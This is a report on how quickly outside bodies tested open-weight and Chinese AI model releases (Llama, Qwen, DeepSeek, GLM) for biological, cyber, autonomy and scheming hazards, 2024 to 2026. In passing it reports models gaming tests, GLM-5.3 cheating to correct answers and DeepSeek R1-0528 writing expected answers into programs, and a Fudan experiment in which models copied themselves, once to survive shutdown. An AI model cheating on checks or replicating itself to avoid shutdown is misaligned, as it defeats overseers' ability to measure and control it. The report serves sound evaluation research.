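# Outside testing of open-weight and non-Western AI models for dangerous capabilities, 2024 to 2026: which releases were tested, and how soon

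## How coverage and delay are measured

Some developers keep their large AI models on their own computers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others also publish the weights, the model's trained numerical parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. These models are called open-weight. Governments, nonprofits, companies and universities test models for hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computer systems. Coverage and lag measure how well this testing keeps pace with releases. Coverage is the share of a stated list of releases that received a serious outside test, and lag is the time from a release to the publication of a test's results. Both figures depend heavily on choices of definition that are easy to overlook.

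The date of a test matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still update its filters, cut off a user or shut the service down after a bad result. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy, retrain, host and share the model out of the developer's sight, and nobody can recall it. A test published after that point cannot change the release, but it can still show defenders which attacks to prepare for and inform the developer's next decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, accordingly places testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before a model's release.

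### Developers, hazards and evaluators

The releases in question come from weakly tied developers, meaning companies with no standing arrangement for outside safety testing before release and few links to the AI safety community (researchers and institutes that work on preventing severe harm from AI). The six that matter most are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba in China, Meta in the United States, and Mistral in France. The label describes a company's ties, not the quality of its own precautions, and it fits Meta least well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists twelve developers in its table of the first frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names the hazards it will watch for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Meta is the only one of the six in the table. Its framework includes a risk level at which it would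 not release a model, but a framework commits a company to its own procedures and does not by itself give outsiders access before release.

Four domains of hazard count here:

- chemical and biological weapons
- offensive cyber, meaning the ability to find and exploit security flaws
- autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, including AI research and development
- scheming, the ability to deceive or work around the people who oversee the model

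These categories are close to what developers and testers already look for. OpenAI's framework covers biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement, and Google's adds misalignment. This report excludes persuasion, which Google and NVIDIA include in their frameworks, as well as bias and privacy.

The US government's testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an order of 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes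 confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directed all departments and agencies to write "superintelligence" instead. The third name probably follows from that order, since the centre still published as CAISI in July 2026. The centre is called CAISI below, whatever the year.

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups results under chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy, and charts the best result so far in each. A model that breaks no record may therefore not appear on the chart. METR is an independent nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own.

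Outside these three, a looser group of organizations also tests models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a private security company, tested the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute examined the same model. University researchers run tests and build tools that others use. For example, a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, one of CAISI's two main cyber benchmarks in 2026.

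### What counts as a serious outside test

A serious outside test is a published test of a named model version, by a body other than the model's developer, that measures at least one hazardous capability and describes its method. It is a multi-hazard test if it measures capability in two or more of the four domains, and a single-hazard test if it measures only one. A refusal-only test records whether a model declines harmful requests. It adds nothing to coverage because it does not show what the model can do. The remaining grade is "none found".

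CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results on both cyber and biology, but it counts as single-hazard because only the cyber tests measured dangerous ability. CAISI had the model try to build working exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and solve 285 hacking puzzles. For biology, CAISI asked the model sensitive questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so a model could get every answer wrong and still score high. CAISI also ran general science benchmarks that contain biology questions, but olympiad problems and graduate-level quizzes are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

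The same assessment gives good evidence for measuring refusal and ability separately. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state one. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust, so the refusal results give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

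Some cases are harder to place.

A public leaderboard can count as outside testing if it publishes a named version's score on a benchmark for a hazardous capability, such as cyberattack, and describes how it ran the test. A blended index is not enough. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model's score on an index of nine tests, including command-line work, scientific coding and graduate-level science questions. None of them targets a hazardous capability, so the index does not count. Concordia AI, which runs a public risk tracker in China, nearly qualifies. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it follows models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, on benchmarks for cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and gives each model a risk index. The index for the GPT and Claude families stays low even though some of their models are among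 the top scorers on the biology benchmarks, which makes sense only if good safety scores lower it. A rising index could therefore mean more ability or fewer refusals. The summary also describes the index for DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's models) as rising and then falling for each family, rather than giving results by version. A separate capability score for a named version would count as a shallow test, and as multi-hazard if it came in two domains. Concordia AI's honesty benchmark would not count toward the scheming domain, since it measures whether a model tells the truth and not how well it could deceive.

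A security vendor's refusal test is easier to grade. If a company that sells protective filters sends a new model a thousand harmful requests and publishes the share the model answered, the test's grade is refusal-only, regardless of the number of requests. The result may still be accurate and useful to a business choosing a chatbot.

OpenAI assessed its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025, and for comparison tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Zhang reports that all three performed about equally on practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. This report counts the comparison as an outside test of the two Chinese models in one domain, because OpenAI developed neither, but notes that OpenAI is a rival developer with an interest in the result. It was deciding whether to release its own model, which would add less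 risk if the open models already available were more dangerous. OpenAI still concluded that gpt-oss could add new biological risk, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that it slanted the comparison.

A test that withholds the model's name does not count as coverage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites work by UK AISI on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. From internal evaluations between January and September 2025, the institute estimated the gap at six to ten months and did not publish a breakdown by model. It clearly tested real open-weight models for a dangerous capability, but outsiders cannot tell which ones, so they cannot count those releases as tested or calculate how soon after release the tests took place. Coverage here therefore includes only public tests, and the true amount of testing is higher by an unknown margin.

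"None found" should be read with similar caution, because a test may be unpublished or reported in another language. NIST describes CAISI's evaluations as unclassified, but the centre also works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which may hold results that will never be published. Japan's institute published its work on GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026, and a search in English could easily miss the coverage by 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

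The grades count the domains tested but do not measure how deeply each was tested. Depth depends largely on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget and settings. Even on mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower when CAISI tested it without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Zhang distinguishes three methods for testing misuse: automated benchmarks, probing by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps human participants. A human trial covering a single hazard could easily be more informative than automated benchmarks covering several. Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the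 ability.

### Counting the days

Lag is a subtraction:

lag = date of publication − date of release

A release and a test can each have more than one date. A release may have a service date, when people can first use the model through its developer's service, and a later weights date, when they can download the parameters. A test has the days when the testers ran it, the day they completed it, and the day they published it.

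Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, so the delay can be measured to either date. GLM-5.3 has two possible start dates. The model came out on 14 August 2026, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. That would put the release of the weights on 28 August. The table gives the lag to CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 and the Japanese test of GLM-5.3.

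| Model and tester | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | 16 June, release | 8 July, tests completed | 22 days (3 weeks 1 day) |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | 16 June, release | 17 July, published | 31 days (4 weeks 3 days) |
| GLM-5.3, Japan's institute | 14 August, service date | 30 October, published | 77 days (11 weeks) |
| GLM-5.3, Japan's institute | 28 August, weights date | 30 October, published | 63 days (9 weeks) |

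Whether GLM-5.2 meets a four-week mark depends on whether delay is measured to the evaluation's completion or to its publication nine days later. The mark matches the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days (four calendar weeks) as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). That period refers to evaluators' working time, so an outside body that starts on release day and takes the recommended time would finish at about four weeks. Much faster results deserve some suspicion as well as credit, because short evaluations leave little time to design good tests or elicit a model's full ability.

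Every lag below ends at publication, because defenders outside the testing body can't use the results before then. The publication date is also the most reliable one. Testers often give only the month of testing, and a completion date can be less certain than it looks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it was still being edited after the cover date. Completion dates are also listed where they exist, because a delay in publishing finished results is a different problem from a slow test.

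When a model's service date and weights date differ, this report gives the lag from each. The lag from the service date measures how quickly testers reacted once they could use the model. The lag from the weights date shows whether anyone could still have acted on the result. It is negative if results come out before the developer releases the weights, and only then can an outside test change the release.

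### Releases that nobody has tested

The median of the observed lags between release and testing understates the typical delay, because a release that nobody has tested has no lag and is left out.

Suppose five models are released, and evaluators publish tests of three of them 1, 3 and 5 weeks after release. The other two are still untested 10 and 20 weeks after release. The median of the three observed lags is 3 weeks. Without the test published at 5 weeks, the median would be 2 weeks, so testing would appear faster even though fewer models had been tested.

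Medical statisticians met this problem long ago, in trials that end while some patients are still alive, and the usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It keeps an untested release in the count for as long as anyone has observed it. At each time when a test appears, take the number of releases still untested just before (n) and the number tested at that point (d). The fraction 1 − d/n is the share that gets past that point untested. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimated share of releases still untested:

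S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, over all test times up to t

| Weeks since release | Untested just before (n) | Tested (d) | 1 − d/n | Share still untested, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.4 |

The median lag is 5 weeks, the first time S is at or below one half. Coverage within four weeks is 2 of 5, or 40%.

With these numbers, plain counting would give the same median, since both untested releases are older than 5 weeks and so rank last. The method becomes useful when some releases are very new, such as a sixth invented model that is untested but only 2 weeks old. Counting it as a failure to test within four weeks would be unfair, and leaving it out would discard the fact that it went two weeks without a test. Kaplan-Meier includes it at week 1, raising n to 6, and drops it before week 3. The share untested falls to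 0.83, then 0.63, then 0.42. The median is still 5 weeks, and the estimated coverage at four weeks is about 37%, between the 2 of 6 from counting the new model as a failure and the 2 of 5 from leaving it out.

The estimate assumes that releases which drop out of observation early would have been tested at the same rate as the others. That may be false if evaluators speed up over time or test only widely publicized models. With few releases, each test shifts the curve a lot, so a difference of a week or two between medians means little. If more than half the releases stay untested, the curve never reaches one half and there is no median. Coverage within a fixed time can still be reported, and it is easier to check.

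### Which releases go on the list

Coverage is the share of releases that were tested, so it depends on which releases are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes ten checkpoints (versions of the weights) in a year. Three are flagships, and one of those is the strongest open-weight model in the world when it appears. If evaluators test that one and one other flagship, coverage is 20% of all checkpoints, 67% of flagships and 100% of the strongest models.

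For dangerous capabilities, a broad list of releases would mostly measure how many minor variants a company publishes, since a small or compressed copy of a model seldom raises a danger that the full model does not. A broad list suits some other purposes. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used one to study how developers and outsiders report on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. It drew candidate models from several public trackers and leaderboards, then covered every official release, including versions fine-tuned by the original developer, for a total of 186 release reports. It left out the cooperative evaluations it found by bodies such as UK AISI and METR because those concern other domains, such as biosecurity.

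The narrowest list includes only models that were the strongest open-weight model of their time. It arguably tracks the danger best, but evaluators often decide which model was strongest. CAISI, for example, used its own tests to judge that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A model that no evaluator tested is less likely to be identified as the strongest, so coverage of this list will tend to look high however many models evaluators test.

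This report uses the middle list, each developer's flagships. It includes a release if one of the six weakly tied developers published its weights between January 2024 and early December 2026 and presented it at launch as its most capable general-purpose model. Smaller sizes, compressed copies and specialised variants released alongside a flagship share its entry. A later version with new weights and its own version name gets a separate entry if the developer presents it as the new flagship, and a test of one version does not count for the next. Models that these developers offer only as a service are excluded, even if outsiders have tested them, because their developers can still withdraw them. The rule relies on companies' own announcements because they are dated, public and unaffected by whether an evaluator later took an interest, although companies have reasons to call many models their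 best yet.

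## Llama 3.1 405B and the other open-weight releases of 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presents it as the first openly available model to rival the best AI models in general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. Its service date and weights date are the same, because people in the United States could use it on WhatsApp and Meta's website that day, and anyone could download the weights. Far stronger open-weight models have since replaced it, but it is a baseline for the releases of 2025 and 2026. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-V2.5, also from 2024, are baselines too. DeepSeek-V3 came out in the last days of the year and is grouped here with the models of 2025.

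### Meta's own risk tests

Meta published its own cyber tests on release day. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had novices and experts attempt hacking challenges with the model as an assistant, and found no statistically significant gain over people using search engines. They also had the model attack a Windows virtual machine alone, following the stages of a ransomware attack, and it made little progress. On toy programs with security flaws, it did better than every other model they ran, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 23%. They acknowledge that the human study could detect only large effects, and that they did not try extra tools or fine-tuning (further training for a narrow purpose) in the ransomware test.

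*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the model family, reports a trial of whether Llama 3 helps people plan chemical or biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored the teams' plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, either overall or when the results were separated by model version (70B or 405B) or by type of scenario (chemical or biological).

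Trials with human participants take far more effort than automated benchmarks, and no outside body appears to have repeated this one. The public evidence on whether Llama 3.1 405B could help someone make such a weapon seems to come mainly from Meta, which wanted to release the model. Meta brought in external experts to probe the model before release, but its announcement doesn't name them or give their results, so their work counts as part of the developer's testing.

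Meta's cyber paper also compares Llama with two rivals' open-weight models, Qwen 2 72B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, in a phishing simulation. A developer's test of rivals' models can count as an outside test, as OpenAI's comparison of Chinese models did, but this one falls outside the four domains. Wan and colleagues measured how well one language model could talk another, playing the victim, into compromising its security, which is closer to persuasion than to finding and exploiting flaws in software.

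### University tests of hacking and self-replication

The earliest outside test found for Llama 3.1 405B is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University. The first version of the paper was published on 15 August 2024, 23 days after the model's release. The announcement from Stanford's research centre CRFM, also titled *Cybench* (2024), is dated 19 August, which would make the lag 27 days. But the announcement also covers OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September, so Stanford must have edited it later, and the paper is the better source for the date.

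Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which hackers find and exploit a flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Each task's difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The model works in a Linux system, issuing one command at a time and reading the output. The models also attempted a guided version of 17 of the tasks, which led them through a series of smaller questions. The table gives the results for the three open-weight models and the two best closed ones.

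| Model | Solved without guidance, of 40 | Solved with guidance, of 17 | Hardest task solved without guidance, by fastest human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 7 (17.5%) | 4 (23.5%) | 11 minutes |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 5 (12.5%) | 5 (29.4%) | 11 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 (7.5%) | 3 (17.6%) | 9 minutes |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 (7.5%) | 1 (5.9%) | 9 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 (5.0%) | 2 (11.8%) | 9 minutes |

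The ranking is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 20% for Llama 3.1 405B's success rate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score falls within that range. Llama also solved one task without guidance but failed it with guidance. It's safer to conclude that every model was weak, since none could solve a task without guidance if it had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes.

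Only Claude 3 Opus refused anything, on four runs, so refusals don't explain Llama's low score. The test setup might explain part of it. In the unguided runs, the model had 15 steps, one chance to submit an answer, and access to only its last three steps, limits a determined attacker would not have.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B because it ranked among the top five models on a general-knowledge leaderboard on 10 August, five days before their paper appeared. They had presumably built most of the benchmark before Meta released the model, so the short lag is probably due as much to timing as to a quick reaction.

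A second cyber test, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), involved more effort per task and used 15 new challenges that models could not have memorised in training. The testers ran 14 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, at least ten times in each setup, and gave a model credit for a challenge if any attempt succeeded. Llama's completion rate changed markedly with the format required for its commands. For GPT-4o, the gap between two formats was almost 25 percentage points, which suggests how much a test with one fixed format can miss. The paper appeared in October 2024, 70 to 100 days after Llama 3.1 405B's release. It also covers Qwen 2 72B and an earlier DeepSeek model, but not Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-V2.5.

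Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave each model tools to run commands on a computer and told it to make a running copy of itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy existed at the end. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama 3.1 70B in 5 of 10. In three of its trials, Llama did not identify what copying itself required. For example, it did not account for the copy needing its own running language model.

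The title overstates what the experiment showed. The model's weights and program files were already in its working folder, and the copy ran on hardware the researchers provided. An AI system trying to spread in the real world would also have to obtain computing power, get its weights past security and avoid detection. Still, the task could take more than 30 steps without human help, so it counts as a shallow test of autonomy. In one variant the system copied itself to survive a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code telling it to replicate when the shutdown signal came, so the experiment does not count as a test of scheming.

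Pan and colleagues published their paper on 9 December 2024. They say only that Qwen2.5 was released in September, so the paper came out between 70 and 99 days after the release.

The researchers who tested self-replication did not run Llama 3.1 405B, possibly in part because of hardware. They chose models that they could run entirely on their own machines. A self-replication test needs space for two copies of a model, and their main setup, with eight A100 graphics processors, could hold two full-precision copies of the smaller models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 405B model at 16-bit precision does not fit on a machine with eight of the newer H100 processors, so Meta ran it on 16. Anyone could download the weights for free, but few university groups could run them this way.

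### Government tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, used Llama 3.1 405B for its first joint exercise. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says that the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the model in October and November 2024 and prepared the findings for a meeting in San Francisco on 20 November, 120 days after the model's release. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together and did not aim for safety results. They used primary-school maths problems, a reading-comprehension test with some unanswerable questions, and a knowledge test in 14 languages. None of these measured a hazardous capability, so the exercise earns no grade, not even refusal-only.

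Its findings on method are still relevant to hazard testing because they show how much elicitation can change a score. On the maths problems, the three institutes' scores first differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how much text they let the model write. Correcting for these differences raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts. Its score was 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK.

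The second testing exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes might have covered Mistral Large 2. Slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean government's institute, list "Mistral Large" as one of two models and Cybench as one of four benchmarks, but do not give the Mistral version. The exercise's main purpose was to explore whether test results change with the language used, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which is closer to a refusal test than a capability test. Without a published Cybench score for a named Mistral version, the exercise adds nothing to the record of dangerous-capability testing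 for Mistral Large 2.

UK AISI ran a much broader set of hazard tests in 2024 but withheld the models' names, so the results can't be counted as a multi-hazard test of any particular release. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reports on five models, labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute gave them 105 hacking challenges, more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, and software tasks to complete without human help. The most capable models solved over half of the hacking challenges meant for high-school students, and several matched experts with PhD-level training on the science questions. Two completed 20 to 40% of the software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, but no model finished a longer one.

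UK AISI did not name the five models, saying only that major labs had released them and that the public already used them. The results therefore can't be attributed to any particular release, and the same is true of the institute's 2025 estimate of how far open-weight models trail in cyber. The five could all be closed models, in which case the tests would add nothing to open-weight coverage. In any case, they can't include Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen2.5, because UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* dates the tests to April 2024, before Meta and Alibaba released those models.

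UK AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, which may encourage developers to cooperate. The developer of a closed model can use the findings to fix its service, but the developer of an open-weight model can apply them only to later versions.

The US centre appears to have published no hazard test of a 2024 open-weight release. NIST's list of the centre's posts, which goes back to November 2024, includes a joint pre-deployment evaluation with UK AISI but no such test.

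### Grades and lags

Under the listing rule, Llama 3.1 70B shares an entry with the 405B model because Meta released them together. The Fudan test therefore appears under both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, though it provides little evidence of what the 405B model could do. Different groups tested Llama 3.1 in two domains, so neither the entry nor any single test qualifies as multi-hazard.

| Release | Outside test and domain | Grade | Lag |
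|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Zhang and colleagues, cyber | Single-hazard | 23 days (3 weeks 2 days) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, cyber | Single-hazard | 70 to 100 days (10 weeks to 14 weeks 2 days) |
| Llama 3.1 70B (same entry) | Pan and colleagues, autonomy | Single-hazard | 139 days (19 weeks 6 days) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Pan and colleagues, autonomy | Single-hazard | 70 to 99 days (10 weeks to 14 weeks 1 day) |
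| Mistral Large 2 | None found | None found | None |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | None found | None found | None |

Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-V2.5 are listed as "none found" because no test of either appears in the university papers' model lists, the descriptions of the network's two exercises or the US centre's list of posts. No separate search was done for each model, and one could still find a test.

On this evidence, two of the four releases received a serious outside test, and only Llama 3.1 405B received one within four weeks. The median of the two first-test lags is between 47 and 61 days. The Kaplan-Meier median, which also counts the other two releases, is 70 to 99 days, because the share still untested does not fall to one half until Qwen2.5's test. A single early test of Mistral Large 2 or DeepSeek-V2.5 would lower that estimate. Beyond these four, the year's flagships included Mixtral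 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, which Cybench covered, and Qwen 2 72B, which 3CB covered.

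## DeepSeek-V3, R1 and V3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen models, in 2025

DeepSeek released the chat model DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to release dates listed with METR's test data. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of thought before answering. METR tested both models for autonomy. Its index of *Evaluation reports* dates the V3 report to 12 February 2025, 48 days after the model's release, and the R1 report to 5 March, 44 days after release.

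### METR's tests of V3 and R1

METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and tested copies of the models hosted by other companies. Because the weights were public, METR needed no permission, and DeepSeek had no say in when the results came out. However, DeepSeek had not explained how its own service lets V3 call software tools, so METR told the model to write its commands as code blocks instead. METR thinks DeepSeek's own interface might have produced better commands. METR also discarded about 3% of its R1 runs because unstable hosting services caused them to time out.

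METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* both use two sets of tasks. The general autonomy suite had 83 tasks for V3 and 76, mostly the same ones, for R1. The tasks cover cyberattack, AI research, software engineering and self-replication, and take a skilled human between 5 minutes and 8 hours. METR made all of them easier than real cybercrime, self-replication or AI research, so a model that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. METR treats failure as good evidence that a model lacks dangerous autonomy, but only if the testers got the model to show most of what it could do.

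METR ran each model as an agent using Triframe, a scaffold (a program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output). At each step, the model wrote a plan and six possible commands, three based on the plan and three written without using it. The model then scored each command twice, and Triframe ran the one with the highest average score. METR usually ran a model at least five times on each task. It then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes a human expert, and reported the task length at which that chance is 50%.

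In METR's tests, V3 completed tasks about 33 minutes long half the time, and R1 did the same for tasks about 35 minutes long. V3 was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and level with the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but behind that model's October 2024 version and OpenAI's o1. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and far behind the October Claude. METR concluded that neither model went beyond the autonomous abilities of existing models. At an 80% success rate, no model METR compared could manage tasks longer than 20 minutes.

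The second set of tasks, RE-Bench, measures AI research and development. METR used six of its seven machine-learning engineering problems, leaving out one on which models often did well by lucky guessing. For comparison, 61 human experts had made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The models worked in 30-minute runs, and METR counted the best of several runs as one longer attempt, so an "eight-hour" score is the best of 16. V3 matched a human expert at the 24th percentile when both had eight hours. R1 matched the 28th percentile, but with 16 hours. METR judged both models too weak to speed up AI research significantly. Its summary of the V3 results places V3 very slightly above GPT-4o, but its detailed results place V3 below, so the two were probably close.

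METR was surprised that R1 improved only marginally on V3 in its long tasks, after DeepSeek had reported gains of 30 and 38 percentage points over V3 on two standard coding benchmarks. R1 recovered poorly from its own mistakes, and in its chain of thought it sometimes invented the output of tools it had not run. DeepSeek's launch benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to how well the model could work alone. Memorisation of test questions by V3 did not explain the mismatch. METR rewrote the questions in a well-known science benchmark and obtained 18 unpublished ones, and V3 did about as well on the rewritten questions as on the originals and better on the unpublished ones.

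It is unclear how much more the two models could have done. METR had to abandon a simpler scaffold that worked for most leading models because V3 did so poorly with it, and less than a week of adjustments noticeably improved R1's performance. In its V3 report, METR speculates that much more elicitation, including fine-tuning for agentic work, would not change the results significantly, but later says that basic training of this kind could greatly increase V3's abilities as an agent. That possibility matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one because anyone with the skill and computing power can do the training.

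Each of the two tests covers only one hazard. The autonomy suite includes hacking tasks, but METR reported one combined figure for all the tasks and no separate cyber score.

A lag of six or seven weeks was not unusual for METR, even with developers that cooperated. Its index marks the DeepSeek reports "No company involvement" and most of the others "Partnership". Early access makes it possible to publish results on the day of a model's release, as METR did for OpenAI's o1-preview, o3 and o4-mini. But METR took 39 days to publish its report on Claude 3.7 and 86 days for GPT-4o.

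### Six DeepSeek and Qwen models on one scale

On 27 June 2025, METR published a preliminary study of four DeepSeek models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. V3-0324 and R1-0528 are updated versions of V3 and R1, named for their release dates of 24 March and 28 May 2025. METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks and combined the results with those from a set of much shorter software tasks. A model's time horizon is again the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

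| Model | Release date | Lag to 27 June 2025 | Time horizon in minutes (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 385 days (55 weeks) | 2.2 (0.7 to 4.7) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 281 days (40 weeks 1 day) | 5.2 (2.2 to 10.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 183 days (26 weeks 1 day) | 18.5 (8.8 to 34.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 158 days (22 weeks 4 days) | 26.9 (13.7 to 50.6) |
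| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 95 days (13 weeks 4 days) | 23.1 (11.0 to 41.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 days (4 weeks 2 days) | 31.2 (13.0 to 63.9) |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous abilities as the leading models of late 2024. On the same scale, R1-0528 falls between the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29 minutes) and o1, from December 2024 (39 minutes). OpenAI's o3, which was already available when DeepSeek released R1-0528, reached 92 minutes.

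The intervals for the four DeepSeek models overlap so much that their order is uncertain. The order also depends on the success rate chosen. At an 80% success rate, R1-0528 managed tasks of only 3.8 minutes, shorter than those R1 or V3-0324 managed. The gap between the DeepSeek and Qwen models is more convincing, though the Qwen models were also older.

V3's time horizon fell from about 33 minutes in February to 18.5 in June, and R1's fell from 35 to 27, although their weights had not changed. METR had changed the tasks and spent about one workday on elicitation for each model. Time horizons are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but not for tracking a model across studies. METR used another AI model to look for cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program, and scored those runs zero. METR confirmed 15 cheating attempts by R1-0528, the most of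 any model in the study but under 2% of that model's runs.

The Fudan University self-replication test was published on 9 December 2024, 81 days after the release date METR gives for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in most of the trials, but METR found it could complete only about half of general tasks that take a human five minutes.

METR did not include Qwen3, which Alibaba had released in late April 2025, so its results for Alibaba cover models from the year before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes delays and skipped releases to limited capacity. NIST ran the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, on two hacking benchmarks, but the November 2025 post that mentions those runs is about how AI agents cheat on tests. It reports how often Qwen3 tried to guess an answer or edit the code it was attacking but gives no score for hacking ability, so the runs don't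 count here as a test of dangerous capabilities.

### A Chinese laboratory tests all four domains

The broadest test of these models came from China. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2025) evaluated 18 models, including V3-0324, R1-0528, two smaller Qwen3 models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B. It finished testing on 10 July 2025, 43 days after R1-0528's release, 108 days after V3-0324's and roughly 10 weeks after Qwen3's. It published the results that month, at most 64 days after R1-0528's release, 129 days after V3-0324's and roughly 13 weeks after Qwen3's.

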